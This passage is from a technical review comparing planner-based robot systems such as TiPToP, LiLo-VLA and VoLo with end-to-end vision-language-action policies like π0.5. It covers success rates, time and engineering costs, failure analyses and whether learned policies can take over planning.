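LiLo-VLA's advantage over π0.5 appears when the order of steps changes. In the order shown in its demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded 83% of the time and LiLo-VLA 78%. In a new order, π0.5 scored zero and LiLo-VLA 85%. On tasks with 9 to 16 skills, LiLo-VLA succeeded 44% of the time and π0.5 again scored zero. Yang and colleagues gave π0.5 one command at a time on these tasks, but it had to move between objects without a motion planner. LiLo-VLA also scored zero when they removed its motion planner, and in a separate test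 without recovery from failed steps, it succeeded 8% of the time.

On a real arm, LiLo-VLA succeeded in 34 of 40 attempts (85%), with five attempts at each of eight tasks. The researchers supplied the sequence of skills, and a person checked whether each skill had worked. The result is therefore good evidence that the robot can carry out a known plan when it gets accurate feedback, but it doesn't measure planning. The researchers didn't run an end-to-end policy on these tasks.

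TiPToP's lead over π0.5 was largest on multi-step scenes, where it succeeded in 23 of 40 attempts and π0.5 in 6. On simple scenes, π0.5 was slightly ahead, with 27 successes to 22. TiPToP's developers ran 25 of the 30 real-robot attempts at multi-step scenes. The outside group from Pennsylvania, whose members are co-authors of the paper, ran only one such scene, where π0.5 succeeded three times and TiPToP once. Across all 15 of that group's scenes, TiPToP succeeded in 42 of 75 attempts and π0.5 in 27. The evidence that TiPToP is better overall is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is better at long tasks.

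A learned policy can also beat the planner if it trains on more relevant data, at least on short tasks. In the simulated benchmark MolmoSpaces, TiPToP did better overall than any entry that hadn't trained on data from the same simulators. But on eight of the nine tasks, a policy that had trained on such data did better than TiPToP, as we would expect from Sutton's argument.

### The cost in time and engineering

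TiPToP spends roughly 7 to 20 seconds on perception and planning, then moves quickly. When it succeeded at putting one packet of crackers on a tray, it took 15 seconds on average, including planning, compared with 32 for π0.5.

GPT-Policy is much slower. Its real tasks took between 5 and 26 minutes on average, and each decision took about 15 seconds when it was picking up a towel. One failed towel attempt used 12 million tokens. In *LADDER*, GPT-Policy averaged between 42 and 71 model calls per attempt, depending on the set of scenes, and VoLo averaged between 19 and 26. The simulator paused during model calls, so LADDER's success rates don't reflect the effect of reacting late.

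VLAs-as-Tools reduces calls to the planner by having the policy estimate its own progress. Along with each set of movements, the policy predicts a number from 0, when a skill has just begun, to 1, when it is complete. The system calls the planner again only if this number stops rising. On LIBERO-Long, consulting the planner every few steps took 57 calls per attempt. With progress estimates, π0.5 needed an average of 0.23 calls after the initial plan.

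The hand-built parts are harder to compare. TiPToP needs definitions of its symbols and actions, an accurate controller and a calibrated camera. LiLo-VLA needs a starting position for each kind of skill and rules for checking the result. Adapting TiPToP to a different arm took a few hours, far less than the 350 hours of demonstrations used to train the competing system. But engineers have to write something new for each kind of action the planner can't yet represent, and kitchen tasks require many such actions.

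### Where planned robots fail

Some failures begin with a wrong description of the scene. TiPToP's default method fills in the hollows of every object, so a banana becomes a much thicker shape. TiPToP failed all ten attempts to put a simulated banana in a bin, while π0.5 succeeded in nine. In *LADDER*, TiPToP found no plan for 5% of subgoals in one-object tasks and for 74% in five-object tasks.

In the developers' own tests, however, physical problems were more common than planning problems. They traced each of 55 failures to one part of the system:

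| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Missed or unstable grasp | 31 |
| Wrong object shape | 13 |
| Object missed or misidentified | 6 |
| No plan found in time | 5 |

TiPToP looks only once, so it can't notice a slipped grasp and try again. The developers suggest repeating perception and planning after each object.

Systems that keep checking the scene during a task often misjudge it. Chen, Hadfield and colleagues tested four models as VoLo's planner, with 90 attempts each. For every model, mistakes about whether a subgoal was complete made up more than two-thirds of the errors, while mistakes in the plan itself were rare. VoLo still recovered in 38 of the 70 attempts in which something went wrong, such as picking up the wrong object, compared with 11 of 86 for π0.5 alone. Both systems had a success rate of only 3% when swapping two objects.

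Slow reactions are a separate problem. VoLo checks the scene every five seconds and each model call takes another one to five seconds, so a plate could slip and break before the planner detects it. Stopping the arm while the model runs is usually safe when the robot is bolted to a table, but a humanoid has to keep balancing. Cheng and colleagues repeatedly saw GPT-Policy's two arms collide, and they call for a safety system that can stop the arms without waiting for the language model.

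Finally, a skill may not carry out the planner's command. VLAs-as-Tools tested π0.5 in familiar LIBERO scenes, giving it the correct command for a changed goal. After ordinary training, π0.5 followed the command in 24.8% of attempts and often carried out the original task instead. Training on labelled segments raised the success rate to only 54.8%.

A planner can also call a skill too early. In *Being-0* (2025), a smaller vision-language model sits between the planner and a humanoid's skills to prevent this. If the planner calls a skill to pick up a cup while the robot is still far from the table, the smaller model sends the robot to the table first. This directly addresses the handoff failures that Rui and colleagues found in BEHAVIOR.

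### What success with a planner proves

People who think robots need structure can point out that these systems work best where end-to-end policies are weakest. TiPToP moved an obstacle that nobody had mentioned, and LiLo-VLA handled new sequences that π0.5 failed on. Both succeeded partly because of software that reasons explicitly about space and was not learned from robot data.

The opposing argument is that the planner is usually a scaled learned model itself. VoLo provides good evidence for this. When Chen, Hadfield and colleagues changed only the planning model, success ranged from 20.0% with the small Qwen3-VL-8B to 41.8% with Claude Opus 4.6, so a more capable general model was enough to double the robot's success with the same skills. This supports the loose claim, but the strict claim would require the planner's abilities to move into the policy.

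GPT-Policy complicates the distinction. One learned model receives the whole instruction and chooses every movement, with no separate system to pick its subgoals. Conventional software moves the joints, but π0.5 also relies on simple controllers. If GPT-Policy counts as an end-to-end policy, the best result in LADDER is evidence for the strict claim. That evidence is weaker because the simulator supplied exact distances and because the model made a choice only every 15 seconds, while catching a slipping plate requires continuous control.

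Some evidence suggests that a policy can learn to do parts of a planner's job. π0.5 learned from human labels to choose its own subgoals, and SHARSA learned to choose subgoals without any labels. The policy in VLAs-as-Tools also learned to judge its own progress, for which VoLo uses a much larger model.

VLAs-as-Tools also measured how much its planner added after the policy had trained on short segments. On LIBERO-Long, π0.5 trained this way scored 96.0% without the planner and 97.2% with it, so most of the gain over the original 92.4% came from training. Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Practising whole tasks brought π0.5 to 80.0%, while practising one segment at a time brought it to 89.0%. The complete system, with further training and a planner, reached 91.2%. Dividing up the task helped mainly during training, by shortening the horizon.

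But LIBERO-Long tests familiar sequences, which leave a planner little to do. A stronger test, which none of the experiments above ran, would start with an orchestrator that can complete thousands of varied tasks. Researchers would record its successful runs, including its recoveries, and train a single policy on them using only the original instructions. They would then test the policy without the orchestrator on new and longer instructions.

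If the policy did almost as well as the orchestrator, planning would look like something more training can replace. A large drop in performance would be harder to interpret. The policy might be too small, since a model that has to send commands many times a second can't be as large or as slow as Astra. It might also need to search while it works. A policy could learn from recordings that a can in front of a packet has to move first, but a crowded cupboard may pose a problem unlike any in the recordings, and solving it could require comparing several sequences of actions before touching anything.
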